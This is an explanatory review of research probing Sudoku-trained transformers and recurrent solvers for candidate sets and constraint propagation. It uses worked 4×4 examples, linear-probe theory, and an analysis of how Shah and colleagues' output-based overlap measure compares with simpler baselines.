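# Candidate sets and constraint propagation inside Sudoku-trained transformers: what probes find and whether the network uses it

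## Sudoku, the networks trained to solve it, and what a probe is

Sudoku is a logic puzzle on a partly filled 9×9 grid. Many people solve it by pencilling the possible digits into each empty cell and crossing out those that are ruled out as the grid fills. Since 2024, several research groups have trained small transformers, networks of the same design as today's language models, to solve Sudoku, then searched inside them for an equivalent of these pencil marks.

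A typical network of this sort is trained on sequences of placements ("9 in row 3, column 5"), without the pencil marks, and learns only to predict the next placement. It might do so by keeping a list of possible digits for each cell, or by some other computation that never forms such a list. To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to recover the list from the network's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output). If the probe does this accurately on puzzles it wasn't trained on, the list is decodable. The network may still not use the list, because the activations could carry it as a by-product that no later step uses. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the encoded list and check that the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

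### The puzzle on a small grid

In a solved Sudoku, each row, column and 3×3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The digits present at the start are the clues, and a proper puzzle has a single solution. The rows, columns and boxes are called units, and there are 27 of them. Each cell belongs to three units and has 20 peers, the other cells in those units: eight in its row, eight in its column and four more in its box. The terms "unit" and "peers" follow *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006), an essay on programming a solver.

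The same rules work on a 4×4 grid with the digits 1 to 4 and 2×2 boxes. In the example below, bold digits are clues. The braces hold each empty cell's elimination candidates, the digits that do not yet appear among its peers. (Solvers with more elaborate strategies arrive at smaller sets, so "candidate set" has more than one meaning.)

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
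| Row 1 | **1** | {2} | {2, 3} | **4** |
| Row 2 | {3, 4} | {2, 4} | **1** | {2, 3} |
| Row 3 | **2** | {1, 4} | {3, 4} | {3} |
| Row 4 | {4} | **3** | {2, 4} | **1** |

The cell in row 3, column 4 is a naked single, meaning it has only one candidate left. Its row already contains a 2 and its column a 4 and a 1, so it must be 3. The cell in row 3, column 2 still has two candidates, but it must be 1 because columns 3 and 4 already contain a 1, which leaves no other place for a 1 in row 3. This is a hidden single, a digit with only one possible cell left in some unit. A solver can spot a naked single from the candidates of one cell, but has to compare cells across a whole unit to spot a hidden single.

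Each placement changes the candidates in other cells. Writing 3 into row 3, column 4 removes 3 from the candidates of the cell above it and the cell to its left, and both become naked singles. Constraint propagation means repeating this step until no candidates change.

Propagation is enough to finish the small grid, but on many 9×9 puzzles the singles run out while cells are still empty. The solver then has to guess, so it picks a cell, usually one with few candidates, tries one of the digits and carries on. If some cell runs out of candidates, the guess was wrong, and the solver backtracks by retracting the guess and everything that followed from it, then trying another digit. The small grid never forces a guess, but it can still show how this works. Suppose a solver tries 2 in row 2, column 2. The cell above it, whose only candidate was 2, now has none, so the solver removes the 2 and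 writes 4.

### Transformers trained on solving traces

A solving trace lists a puzzle's clues, then the placements in the order a solver program made them, and in some versions also the guesses and retractions. A transformer reads the trace as a sequence of tokens, the basic symbols of its vocabulary, and learns to predict each token from those before it.

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) wrote each placement as three tokens for row, column and digit, so a 3 in row 3, column 4 becomes 3, 4, 3. Their solver applied seven strategies that human players commonly use, easier ones first, and never guessed. They discarded the puzzles it could not finish, which left 1.9 million. Five of the seven strategies only eliminate candidates, and the training data doesn't record these eliminations because the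 sequences contain only placements.

The order of the cells made a large difference. When Shah and colleagues listed them from top left to bottom right, the network solved 7.2% of test puzzles completely. With the solver's order it solved 87.18%, or 94.21% with a beam search that kept the five most probable partial sequences. When the solver supplied the position of the next easy cell and the network had only to fill in the digit, it got 99.02% of the digits right, so most of its remaining errors came from choosing a cell too early. The token format may also have contributed to these errors. Each triple includes the cell's row and column but not its box, and the network more often overlooked easy cells whose digit followed from the box.

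Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, fused the three tokens into a single number from 111 to 999, so the same placement becomes 343 and sequences are a third as long. Their solver uses only naked and hidden singles and guesses when these run out. The traces therefore need extra tokens: one for the end of the rule-based steps, one for the number of active guesses, and one for a dead end, after which the solver tries another digit in the same cell. The network solved 98.9% of randomly generated puzzles, including those that Shah and colleagues would have filtered out.

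At each rule-based step, the training target includes every placement that the rules currently force, not only the next one in the trace. The network therefore learns something about the state of the constraints directly from its labels, which bears on the claim that these networks never see candidate information.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, reused the one-token format and the architecture but returned to the ordinary target, the single next token. They applied the training loss only to tokens after the clues, so the network isn't trained to predict the puzzle itself. Their vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each combination of 81 cells and 9 digits, and five special tokens. A clues-end token separates the puzzle from the solution. A push token opens a guessed branch, and a pop token closes a failed one. The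 other two mark a solved puzzle and pad short sequences.

Their solver, modelled on Norvig's, first writes out all available naked singles in random order, then hidden singles. It guesses only when it has neither, choosing a random cell among those with the fewest candidates. For the 4×4 grid above, a trace would list the six clues, the clues-end token and then the three naked singles in random order. The randomness keeps the network from relying on a fixed sequence of cells. After training on 2.7 million puzzles, the network solved 97.5% of 150,000 held-out ones.

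The two formats let researchers test a network in different ways. With three tokens per cell, they can supply any row and column and see which digits the network assigns the highest probability there, even if it would have filled a different cell. A network with one token per placement chooses the cell and digit together, from all 729 combinations.

### Inside the transformer

All three groups used the same design, with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, a width of 576 and about 42 million parameters in total. The width is the length of the vector the network uses to represent each token.

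That vector is the start of the residual stream. At every position in the sequence, each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Because layers only add, what an early layer added stays available to later ones unless another contribution cancels it.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give the other positions (its query–key, or QK, circuit) and what to copy from them into the residual stream (its output–value, or OV, circuit). These transformers are causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. For example, a head could put most of its weight on the tokens that place digits in one box and copy which digits those are.

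The second part of each layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and here has 3,456 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to one pattern and hardly at all to others.

After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to any other token's by about 2.7.

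In this design, an empty cell has no token of its own. If the network builds candidate lists for the whole board before placing its first digit, the obvious place to look for them is the clues-end token, which comes after all the clues and before the first move. Kniazev and Fijalkow took most of their measurements there. The vector at that position has 576 entries, while a full list of candidates contains up to 729 yes-or-no facts.

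### Recurrent solvers

Other networks are trained without traces. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a network of the same name, HRM, which takes in the unsolved grid, outputs all 81 digits at once and then revises them over repeated passes. It is trained on puzzles paired with their solutions, with no intermediate steps, so it has to learn its own method of solving them.

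HRM keeps two sets of vectors, a low-level state L and a high-level state H, each with one vector of 512 numbers for every cell. Two modules, both four-layer transformers, update the states in turn:

L ← f(L, H + x)

H ← g(H, L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle, f the low-level module and g the high-level one. In the standard setting, L changes twice, then H once, and the cycle runs a second time. These six updates make up a segment. At the end of each segment, an output layer computes logits for every cell from H alone. Both states then carry over into the next segment, for up to 16 segments. A small additional output learns during training when to stop, but researchers who study the network usually run all 16 segments. Every cell can attend to every other because attention in HRM is not causal.

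During training, Wang and colleagues compared the output with the correct solution after every segment but did not pass the error signal back into earlier segments. Each segment therefore learns to improve whatever states it receives. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) calculated in *Less is More* that running the same two modules repeatedly gives the 27-million-parameter network an effective depth of 384 layers.

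The depth matters because the puzzles are hard. Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme, a collection on which a strong conventional solver needs an average of 22 backtracks per puzzle. HRM, trained on variations of 1,000 of these puzzles, solves 55% of the test set. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared several designs of about the same size on 500 of the puzzles. A single-pass transformer solved at most 0.4%, while a recurrent one with a single state reached 51.4%. Recurrence therefore accounts for most of the gain, and HRM's split into two levels adds little to accuracy.

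The contents of the two states are less clear. Wang and colleagues read out the provisional grid at intermediate steps and thought the sequence resembled depth-first search with backtracking, but they left open which algorithm the network implements. Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed a simpler interpretation, in which H encodes the current solution and L is working memory. A successor built on that idea replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network and solves 87% of the same test puzzles. Under either interpretation, candidate sets could be in L, H, both or neither.

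### Linear and nonlinear probes

Researchers train a probe after the network's own training is over. They freeze the network's weights, run the network on a set of puzzles and record the activations at a chosen layer and position. For each board, an ordinary program computes the right answer to a question such as "is 4 an elimination candidate in row 3, column 2?" The probe learns to predict these answers from the recorded activations, and the researchers then score it on puzzles it was not trained on.

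A linear probe for a yes-or-no property f has the form

P(f=1|x) = σ(w·x + b)

where x is now the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, b is a single number and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. Statisticians know this as logistic regression. For the 576-number residual stream, the probe has 577 adjustable numbers. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a vector lies along that direction, the more confidently the probe answers yes. Kniazev and Fijalkow fitted their probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others, with a separate probe for each property and layer. If a question has more than two answers, such as which digit occupies a cell, the probe has one set of weights per answer and picks the answer with the highest score.

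Freezing the network guarantees that training the probe puts no new information into it, but the probe may still do more than read what is there. A probe learns from correct labels, and if it is flexible enough, it can compute an answer that the network never worked out. A linear probe has limited scope for this because it can only weigh and add. For example, suppose one number records whether 4 is still possible in a cell and another records whether 7 is. No weighted sum of the two separates the cases where exactly one of the digits is possible from the rest, so a linear probe could identify those cases only if the activations already contained the combination in some form.

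A nonlinear probe can form the combination itself. The usual choice is a small MLP, which passes the activations through one or more layers of neurons before the final weighted sum. Rodrigues and Kang used layers of 512 and 256 neurons, giving the probe roughly 394,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 513 for a linear probe on the same HRM vector. High accuracy from such a probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but is weaker evidence that the network has it in a form its next layer could readily use.

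Unlike an MLP probe, a linear probe also gives experimenters a single direction, w, to intervene on. They can remove w from the activations, or push the activations along it, while the network is running. Rodrigues and Kang therefore based their interventions on linear probes and trained MLP probes only to check whether the linear ones had missed anything.

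## What "candidate set" can mean, and how hard each version is to compute

The labels used to train a probe depend on which digits count as possible. Kniazev and Fijalkow used elimination candidates. Shah and colleagues used solver candidates, the digits left once a solver has also applied its elimination strategies. A labeling program could also fill in the forced cells before listing the remaining candidates, or solve the puzzle and list only the correct digit. These four versions need very different amounts of computation, and a classifier can predict elimination candidates correctly from the clues alone, without using the transformer.

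### Four versions on one grid

The 4×4 grid below has five clues, in bold, and one solution. The braces hold elimination candidates. Cells are named by row and column, so r1c4 is row 1, column 4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | **3** | {2, 4} |
| Row 2 | **3** | **4** | {1} | {2} |
| Row 3 | {2, 4} | {2, 3} | {4} | **1** |
| Row 4 | {1, 4} | {1, 3} | **2** | {3, 4} |

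The second version runs in rounds. In each round, a program finds every naked single and hidden single on the current board, fills them all at once, and recomputes the elimination candidates. Zero rounds give the original elimination candidates. On this grid, the first round fills six cells. Three of them (r2c3, r2c4 and r3c3) are naked singles. The other three are hidden singles, because r1c4 is the only place for a 4 in row 1, r3c2 the only place for a 3 in row 3, and r4c4 the only place for a 3 in column 4. The second round fills four more cells, and the third fills the last cell, r1c1.

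Solver candidates reflect strategies that remove digits without placing any. Cells r1c1 and r1c2 form a naked pair because both can hold only 1 or 2. Together they use up both digits, so r1c4, in the same row, cannot be 2. An XY-wing uses three cells. If r1c1 is 1, r4c1 must be 4, and if r1c1 is 2, r1c4 must be 4. Either way, r4c1 or r1c4 is 4, so r4c4, a peer of both, cannot be 4.

The last version keeps the digits that a cell takes in at least one complete solution. If the puzzle has a unique solution, each cell's candidate set contains only the correct digit.

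| Cell | Elimination candidates | After one round | After the naked pair and the XY-wing | Consistent with a full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1c1 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1} |
| r1c2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {2} |
| r1c4 | {2, 4} | filled with 4 | {4} | {4} |
| r2c3 | {1} | filled with 1 | {1} | {1} |
| r2c4 | {2} | filled with 2 | {2} | {2} |
| r3c1 | {2, 4} | {2} | {2, 4} | {2} |
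| r3c2 | {2, 3} | filled with 3 | {2, 3} | {3} |
| r3c3 | {4} | filled with 4 | {4} | {4} |
| r4c1 | {1, 4} | {1, 4} | {1, 4} | {4} |
| r4c2 | {1, 3} | {1} | {1, 3} | {1} |
| r4c4 | {3, 4} | filled with 3 | {3} | {3} |

The fourth column assumes that the program looks for both patterns in the original candidates. If it applied the naked pair first, r1c4 would have one candidate left, the XY-wing would no longer fit, and r4c4 would keep both its digits until the next placement. A solver that tries easy strategies first would never reach either pattern, because singles finish this grid. Solver candidates therefore depend on which strategies the solver uses and in what order.

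Solver candidates also depend on earlier steps in the solution. *Exact Method for Generating Strategy-Solvable Sudoku Clues* (Nishikawa and Toda, 2020) describes the state of a puzzle with two functions, one for the digits already placed and one for the candidates. At the start, the placed digits determine the candidates. Later, there can be fewer candidates than the placed digits imply, because eliminations stay in force. Two solvers can therefore have different candidate sets for the same board, so a probe trained on solver candidates is trained to match one particular solver.

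### How much work each version takes

Elimination candidates need one pass over the board, with 20 peers to check per cell. Filling forced cells in rounds takes longer because each round depends on the one before. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026), this procedure completes 88.5% of 18,000 test puzzles, with a median of seven rounds. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, ran it on 32,000 puzzles and completed 29,658, though that collection contains as many nearly full grids as sparse ones. Williams also found no forced cell at the start of 64 puzzles from a list of especially hard ones, so any number of rounds leaves their elimination candidates unchanged.

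*The Propagation Depth of Local Consistency* (2014) explains that the main obstacle to shortening such a chain with a parallel machine is that some values become impossible only after others have. *A Review of Literature on Parallel Constraint Solving* (2018) reports Kasif's 1990 proof that arc consistency is P-complete in general, which means that parallel processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically in the worst case. Arc consistency is a general form of constraint propagation that, on Sudoku's "these two cells differ" constraints, amounts to repeated naked singles. The theorem concerns problems of growing size, so it sets no limit for a 9×9 grid. Still, a transformer with eight layers has only eight steps to work through rounds before it outputs a placement. Writing the placement down helps because the next prediction can start from it.

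The five elimination strategies in Shah and colleagues' solver are naked pairs, naked triplets, locked candidates, XY-wings and unique rectangles. Eppstein (2012), in *Solving Single-digit Sudoku Subproblems*, gives an example of a locked candidate in a 9×9 puzzle where the top middle box has two cells left for a 6, both in the box's middle column. One of them must take the 6, so no other cell in that column can. Unlike the other four strategies, unique rectangles remove digits that would allow a second solution, so the strategy is sound only if the puzzle has just one.

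*Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) connects naked pairs, triplets and related strategies to Hall sets. A Hall set is k cells in one unit whose candidates together include only k digits. Those cells must take those digits, so no other cell in the unit can. A naked single is the case k = 1. Hidden singles also fit, because if only one of a unit's five empty cells can take a 7, the other four have only four digits between them and form a Hall set. Together, the naked and hidden strategies capture everything that follows from a single unit. They don't include the XY-wing, which combines several units.

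Adding a few such strategies to singles solves many more puzzles. Nishikawa and Toda tested the 49,151 known puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest a proper puzzle can have. Naked singles alone solved none of them, while naked singles, hidden singles and locked candidates together solved 37,373.

Each of Shah and colleagues' strategies runs in polynomial time on larger grids, but elimination can be much harder. The Nishio rule applies to one digit at a time. It keeps a cell as a possible place for the digit only if the cell belongs to a complete arrangement of that digit, which has one copy in every row, column and box, all in cells where the digit is still possible. On a 9×9 grid there are 46,656 arrangements to check, which is easy for a computer. Eppstein proved that the exact rule is NP-hard on n×n grids, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The same is true of solving the whole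 puzzle, which the fourth version of the candidate set requires.

For puzzles that singles alone can solve, the second and fourth versions eventually coincide. Every step is forced, so completing the grid also proves that the solution is unique.

### Elimination candidates follow from a sum over the clues

The first version is easier than the others in a more exact sense, which matters for linear probes. Describe the board by 729 numbers, one for each pairing of a cell i with a digit d. Let x(i, d) be 1 if cell i contains d and 0 otherwise. For an empty cell c, count how many of its peers contain d:

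N(c, d) = Σ x(i, d), summed over the peers i of c

By definition, d is an elimination candidate of c exactly when N(c, d) = 0. In the grid above, no peer of r1c4 contains a 2, so N(r1c4, 2) = 0 and 2 is a candidate. One peer, r1c3, contains a 3, so N(r1c4, 3) = 1 and 3 is not a candidate.

A yes-or-no function of such indicators is a linear threshold function if some weighted sum of them lies above a fixed threshold in every "yes" case and at or below it in every "no" case. Whether d is an elimination candidate for c is such a function. In the probe formula σ(w·x + b), one solution gives d's indicator at each peer of c a weight of −20, gives all other indicators a weight of 0, and sets b = 10. If no peer contains d, the output is σ(10), or about 0.99995. If one peer does, it is σ(−10), or about 0.00005, and more copies of d lower it further. Giving the cell's own nine indicators a weight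 of −20 also makes the classifier output "no" for filled cells.

A linear classifier that receives the raw clues in this form can therefore identify every elimination candidate on every board without any network, which is why probing studies need a baseline trained on the raw input. It can also detect whether a digit is present in a given row, column or box. Because a unit contains each digit at most once, the digit's indicators over the unit's nine cells sum to 1 if the digit is present and 0 if it is absent.

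### Why singles do not

Identifying a naked single requires a conjunction of facts, while eliminating a candidate requires only one. *From Constraints to Resolution Rules, Part I* (2013) writes Sudoku's basic deductions as logical rules. Under these rules, a solver can eliminate a digit from a cell if any peer contains it, but can place a naked single only if that digit is possible in the cell and no other digit is.

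No linear rule on the clues can check that conjunction, and four small boards prove it. In the 4×4 grid, the solution for r1c1 is 1. Suppose r1c4 already contains its 4. Then r1c1 is a naked single exactly when 2 and 3 are both eliminated, each through either the row or the column. In the solved grid, the row contains 2 at r1c2 and 3 at r1c3, and the column contains 3 at r2c1 and 2 at r3c1. Each board below shows the 4 and two of these four placements.

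| Placements shown besides the 4 | Candidates of r1c1 | Naked single? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at r1c2 and 3 at r1c3 (both digits by row) | {1} | yes |
| 2 at r3c1 and 3 at r2c1 (both digits by column) | {1} | yes |
| 3 at r1c3 and 3 at r2c1 (one digit twice) | {1, 2} | no |
| 2 at r1c2 and 2 at r3c1 (the other digit twice) | {1, 3} | no |

Each of the four placements appears once in the "yes" boards and once in the "no" boards. So if a linear rule gives the boards scores s₁ to s₄, in the order of the table, then whatever its weights are,

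s₁ + s₂ = s₃ + s₄

A correct rule would need s₁ and s₂ above its threshold and s₃ and s₄ at or below it. The left side would then be larger than the right, which is impossible. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) states the classical theorem that a function fails to be a linear threshold function exactly when equally many "yes" and "no" inputs, with repeats allowed, can have the same sum. The argument here is the easy half of that theorem.

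The argument does not depend on these boards being so sparse. Filling in the eight cells that are not peers of r1c1 turns all four boards into proper puzzles without changing r1c1's elimination candidates. The construction also works for any cell of a solved 9×9 grid. Each of the eight other digits appears once in the cell's row and once in its column, so six of them can stay fixed in the row while the remaining two vary as above.

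Hidden singles have the same form, with cells in the place of digits. A digit is a hidden single in a row if every other cell of the row is closed to it, either because the cell is already full or because one of its peers contains the digit. With 4 again at r1c4, digit 1 is a hidden single at r1c1 if r1c2 and r1c3 are both closed. Filling both cells closes them, as does placing a 1 at r4c2, which closes r1c2, and another at r2c3, which closes r1c3. Filling r1c2 and placing the 1 at r4c2 closes r1c2 twice and leaves r1c3 open. Similarly, filling r1c3 and placing the 1 at r2c3 leaves r1c2 open. The two "yes" boards and the two "no" boards again contain the same placements in total.

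The proof excludes a perfect linear rule, but a good one may well exist on ordinary puzzles. A cell with many filled peers is more likely to be a naked single, and a linear classifier can count filled peers. A probe that finds singles with fair accuracy might be relying only on that count.

### From gathered clues to deductions

If the network converts each count N(c, d) to 1 when it is zero and to 0 otherwise, a linear probe can recognise singles. A naked single is a cell whose nine values add up to 1. For a hidden single, the probe has to compare the cell's value for the digit with those of the other cells in the unit, which is also a weighted sum. The conversion is the hard part because no weighted sum can do it, but a neuron in an MLP layer can.

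The extra work does appear to be harder for small networks. In *Achieving and Understanding Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Systematic Reasoning in Small-Scale Transformers*, Nam, Abdool and colleagues (2022) trained three-layer transformers on 6×6 grids. The prompt named a cell, a digit and a unit, and the network had to determine whether the digit was a hidden single there. Networks that answered immediately were right on 87.8% of new puzzles, compared with 99.9% for networks that first wrote out, cell by cell, whether the digit could go elsewhere in the unit. Nam and colleagues concluded that a single pass is insufficient for the strategy, but this probably reflects the size of their network, since Kniazev and Fijalkow's eight-layer transformer learned to place hidden singles without written steps.

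The same distinction determines what a linear probe can show. A probe that recovers elimination candidates at the clues-end token shows that attention has brought the clues together there. The network may only have added them up, with the probe supplying the cut-off between zero and one. If a linear probe finds naked singles clearly better than a linear classifier on the raw clues does, the network has done more than add the clues. Recovering candidates after one or more rounds is evidence of computation for the same reason, since a digit then disappears from a cell's list when some peer is forced to take it. Whether networks represent those later rounds is an empirical question. None of this applies to an MLP probe, which can turn counts into yes-or-no values by itself.

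Guesses make even elimination candidates harder to compute. The sum N(c, d) runs over the digits now on the board, but a transformer reads the whole trace, including placements that the solver later took back. Suppose a solver guesses 2 in r1c1 of the grid above. That removes 2 from r1c4 and leaves only 4. After the pop token, 2 is again a candidate of r1c4, but the token that placed the 2 is still in the sequence, and a plain sum over all the tokens would still count it. To get the candidates right, the network has to identify which placements the pop token cancelled. Recovering elimination candidates after a retraction is therefore stronger evidence than recovering them at the clues-end token. Shah and colleagues' traces contain no guesses, so they cannot provide this evidence.

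## Candidate sets read from the network's output probabilities

The earliest evidence that a Sudoku-trained transformer separates possible digits from impossible ones comes from its output. In 2024, Shah and colleagues compared the digits that their network ranked highest in each empty cell with solver candidates, the digits that their solver had not yet ruled out. The two sets overlapped by more than 93% on average. But a network that computes only elimination candidates might come close to that figure, so the result is weak evidence that the network uses the solver's more advanced strategies.

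The network is a 42-million-parameter transformer trained on 1.8 million puzzles. Each training sequence lists the cells in the order the solver filled them, but records none of the solver's eliminations. The network solves 87.18% of 100,000 test puzzles with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and 94.21% with beam search.

### The readout

Shah and colleagues stopped each puzzle when 35 cells were full, then 40, and so on up to 75. At each stop, they took the solver's candidate set for every empty cell. They then appended the row and column tokens of one cell to the placements so far, whether or not the network would have filled that cell next, and ranked the nine digits by their logits. If the solver's set had k digits, the network's top k digits counted as its own set. The score for the cell is

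|solver's set ∩ network's top k| / k

Suppose the solver's set is {2, 5, 8} and the network's ranking begins 5, 2, 7, 8. The network's top three digits include two of the solver's three, so the score is 67%. Shah and colleagues averaged this score over all the empty cells at each stop.

| Filled cells | Empty cells | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 46 | 93.19% |
| 40 | 41 | 93.23% |
| 45 | 36 | 94.14% |
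| 50 | 31 | 94.81% |
| 55 | 26 | 94.70% |
| 60 | 21 | 96.60% |
| 65 | 16 | 97.71% |
| 70 | 11 | 98.54% |
| 75 | 6 | 99.37% |

If every set had three digits, an overlap of 93.19% would mean roughly one wrong digit in every fifth cell.

These averages include only puzzles that the network solved correctly, which makes the sample easier than the test set. The network solves nearly all of the easiest puzzles but only about half of those with a difficulty rating between 3 and 3.5 (the rating reflects how much another solver had to guess). The averages also leave out the start of each puzzle. According to Shah and colleagues, puzzles start with at least 50 empty cells, so the network has already filled at least four cells by the time 35 are full.

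### What simpler networks would score

A network that ranked the digits at random would have an expected overlap of k/9, because each of the solver's k digits has a k in 9 chance of being among the top k. According to Shah and colleagues, many empty cells have two to five possible digits on average, so random ranking would score between 22% and 56%, far below the network's scores.

Elimination candidates are a much stronger baseline. Suppose a cell has e elimination candidates and the solver has narrowed them to k. A network that computes only elimination candidates would rank all e above the other digits, but in no particular order. Its top k digits would be a random choice from those e, so on average a fraction k/e of them would match the solver's candidates.

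A slightly better network might also rank the correct digit first. The solver's set always includes that digit, so the network gets one match for certain and picks its other k − 1 digits at random from the remaining e − 1. Its expected overlap is

(1 + (k − 1)² / (e − 1)) / k

for e greater than 1. The table gives the expected scores for several set sizes.

| Solver candidates (k) | Elimination candidates (e) | Random ranking | Elimination candidates only | Elimination candidates, correct digit first |
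|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 22% | 67% | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% | 75% | 78% |
| 3 | 5 | 33% | 60% | 67% |

Both of the simpler networks score 100% whenever the two sets are the same. The sets are the same at every step of a puzzle that can be solved with singles alone, because the solver never needs its five elimination strategies. Even on harder puzzles, a naked pair or an XY-wing changes the candidates in only some of the cells.

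The five-clue 4×4 grid in the previous section shows how little this can lower the average. The naked pair removes one digit from r1c4 and the XY-wing removes one from r4c4, while the other nine empty cells keep their elimination candidates. A network that computes only elimination candidates would average 50% in the two changed cells and 100% in the rest, or 91% overall. If it could also find hidden singles, it would rank the correct digit first in both changed cells and score 100% without detecting either pattern.

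On the 9×9 puzzles, a network that computes only elimination candidates would reach 93.19% if the two sets differed in 27% of the empty cells, with three of four digits remaining each time. The real percentage of differing cells is unknown because the published averages are not broken down by strategy or set size. The rise to 99.37% also doesn't settle whether the network computes more than elimination candidates. As the grid fills, cells have fewer elimination candidates and the two sets probably match more often, so a network that computes only those candidates would improve too.

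A more direct test would use only the cells where the sets differ. In each cell, it would compare the network's probabilities for a digit that the solver removed with an advanced strategy and an incorrect digit that it kept. A network that computes only elimination candidates would rank the kept digit higher half the time, so a clearly higher rate would be evidence of further deductions. No one appears to have published this test or a replication of the original measurement. Kniazev and Fijalkow, whose network is the closest later counterpart, instead trained probes and labelled their data with elimination candidates only.

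The readout also takes k, the number of candidates, from the solver. Suppose the network gives 5 a probability of 97%, 2 a probability of 2%, 8 a probability of 0.5%, and every other digit less. This output counts as {5} if the solver has one candidate and as {2, 5, 8} if it has three, and it can score 100% in both cases. A high score therefore shows that the network ranks the solver's candidates above the other digits, but not whether its output indicates how many candidates there are.

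*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes a network whose output determines the size of each candidate set. It produces 729 separate confidences, one for each digit in each cell, and a digit is no longer a candidate when its confidence falls below a threshold. But the network receives candidate sets as input and is designed to output them, so its results can't show whether a network trained only on placements forms them on its own.

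### Why a perfect predictor would score lower

Each puzzle has one solution, so the board determines the correct digit for each cell. A predictor with unlimited computation would give that digit a probability of 1 and the other eight a probability of 0. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle for masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order. Their training loss is lowest when their predictions match the true probabilities given the visible tokens.

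A perfect predictor would score badly on the overlap measure. It would give all its probability to the correct digit, leaving the other eight tied, and the readout would choose among them arbitrarily. With three solver candidates, the expected overlap would be 50%. The network scores much higher because it mostly ranks the digits that the solver has ruled out below the remaining candidates. This ranking is informative about the network's computation because the network is not a perfect predictor. It may not have computed the correct digit, or it may have done so while its logits still carry the results of earlier steps.

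Independent evidence indicates that networks of this kind cannot work out every cell at once. When Shah and colleagues trained the same architecture to fill cells in random order, it got about 52% of the digits right and solved about 1% of the puzzles. Kim and colleagues trained a masked diffusion model with 6 million parameters on the same puzzles. It solved 6.88% when it filled cells in random order, whereas a perfect predictor would solve every puzzle in any order.

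The same model solved 89.49% of puzzles when it chose cells by the gap in probability between their two most likely digits, but only 18.51% when it chose the cell with the highest single probability. Kim and colleagues explain that several digits in a Sudoku cell often have similar probabilities, so even when one digit's probability is high, another's may be nearly as high. A model that divided its probability among the remaining candidates would produce such near-ties, but the accuracy figures alone cannot show that the competing digits were the solver's candidates.

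Shah and colleagues' network was also not directly trained to rank candidates correctly in every empty cell. In its training sequences, a row and column appear only once the solver has determined the digit that follows. The readout supplies many other cells, including some whose digit the solver could not yet determine, so the network has to generalize to prompts unlike those in training. The ranking still holds up on these prompts, and one simple rule would produce much of it. To fill a naked single, the network has to lower the logits of all digits that appear among the cell's peers. If it does the same for any row and column it receives, the output will rank elimination candidates first in every cell.

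The overlap also doesn't measure the order of digits within the top k, which matters once the solver is stuck. At that point, every empty cell has at least two solver candidates, yet the network still has to place a digit. Kim and colleagues report that the network solves 32.57% of the roughly 1.1 million puzzles that Shah and colleagues had discarded because their solver could not finish them. Giannoulis and colleagues report 67.16% for the whole collection of 3 million.

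The network might use deductions that the solver lacks, or it might guess well. Giannoulis and colleagues found that one well-chosen guess, combined with singles, is enough to solve 99.8% of randomly generated puzzles. Picking the right digit from two candidates in a suitable cell could therefore solve many of these puzzles without any deduction beyond singles.

### Reading outputs and reading activations

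Shah and colleagues write in their abstract that they decoded the candidate sets "through linear probing". In the body of the paper, they explain that they use "probing" in a broader sense, since they read the logits directly without training even a linear function. The term partly fits because a transformer's output layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the final activations, as a linear probe would. However, the network learned those weights by training to predict placements, not from candidate labels as a probe would.

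The output readout has the advantage of not using a classifier trained on candidate sets, so no such classifier could have computed the sets itself. The only outside information it uses is the value of k. The readout is also close to the network's behavior, since greedy decoding would write the top-ranked digit. The digits ranked second to k-th do not affect greedy decoding at that step, although a beam search can still follow them.

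The readout covers only one cell at a time. With 35 cells filled, each of the 46 empty cells needs its own prompt. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network implicitly keeps track of candidate sets, but their measurements would look the same if it computed each cell's candidates from scratch after receiving that cell's row and column. To show that the network holds many sets at once, researchers have to recover them from activations at a single position, before any prompt specifies a cell.

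A network with one token per placement comes closer to this, because it gives a logit to every digit in every cell at each step. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their network's output layer to the residual stream just before the last MLP, a technique known as the logit lens, and compared the logits of the nine digits in each cell that was a naked single. The correct digit ranked first in 98.77% of more than a million cases. Some boards had several naked singles, so the same vector could rank the digits correctly in more than one cell, with no prompt for any of them. However, a naked single has only one elimination candidate, so this measurement cannot show whether the network also eliminates digits by more advanced strategies.

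## Candidate sets read from internal activations

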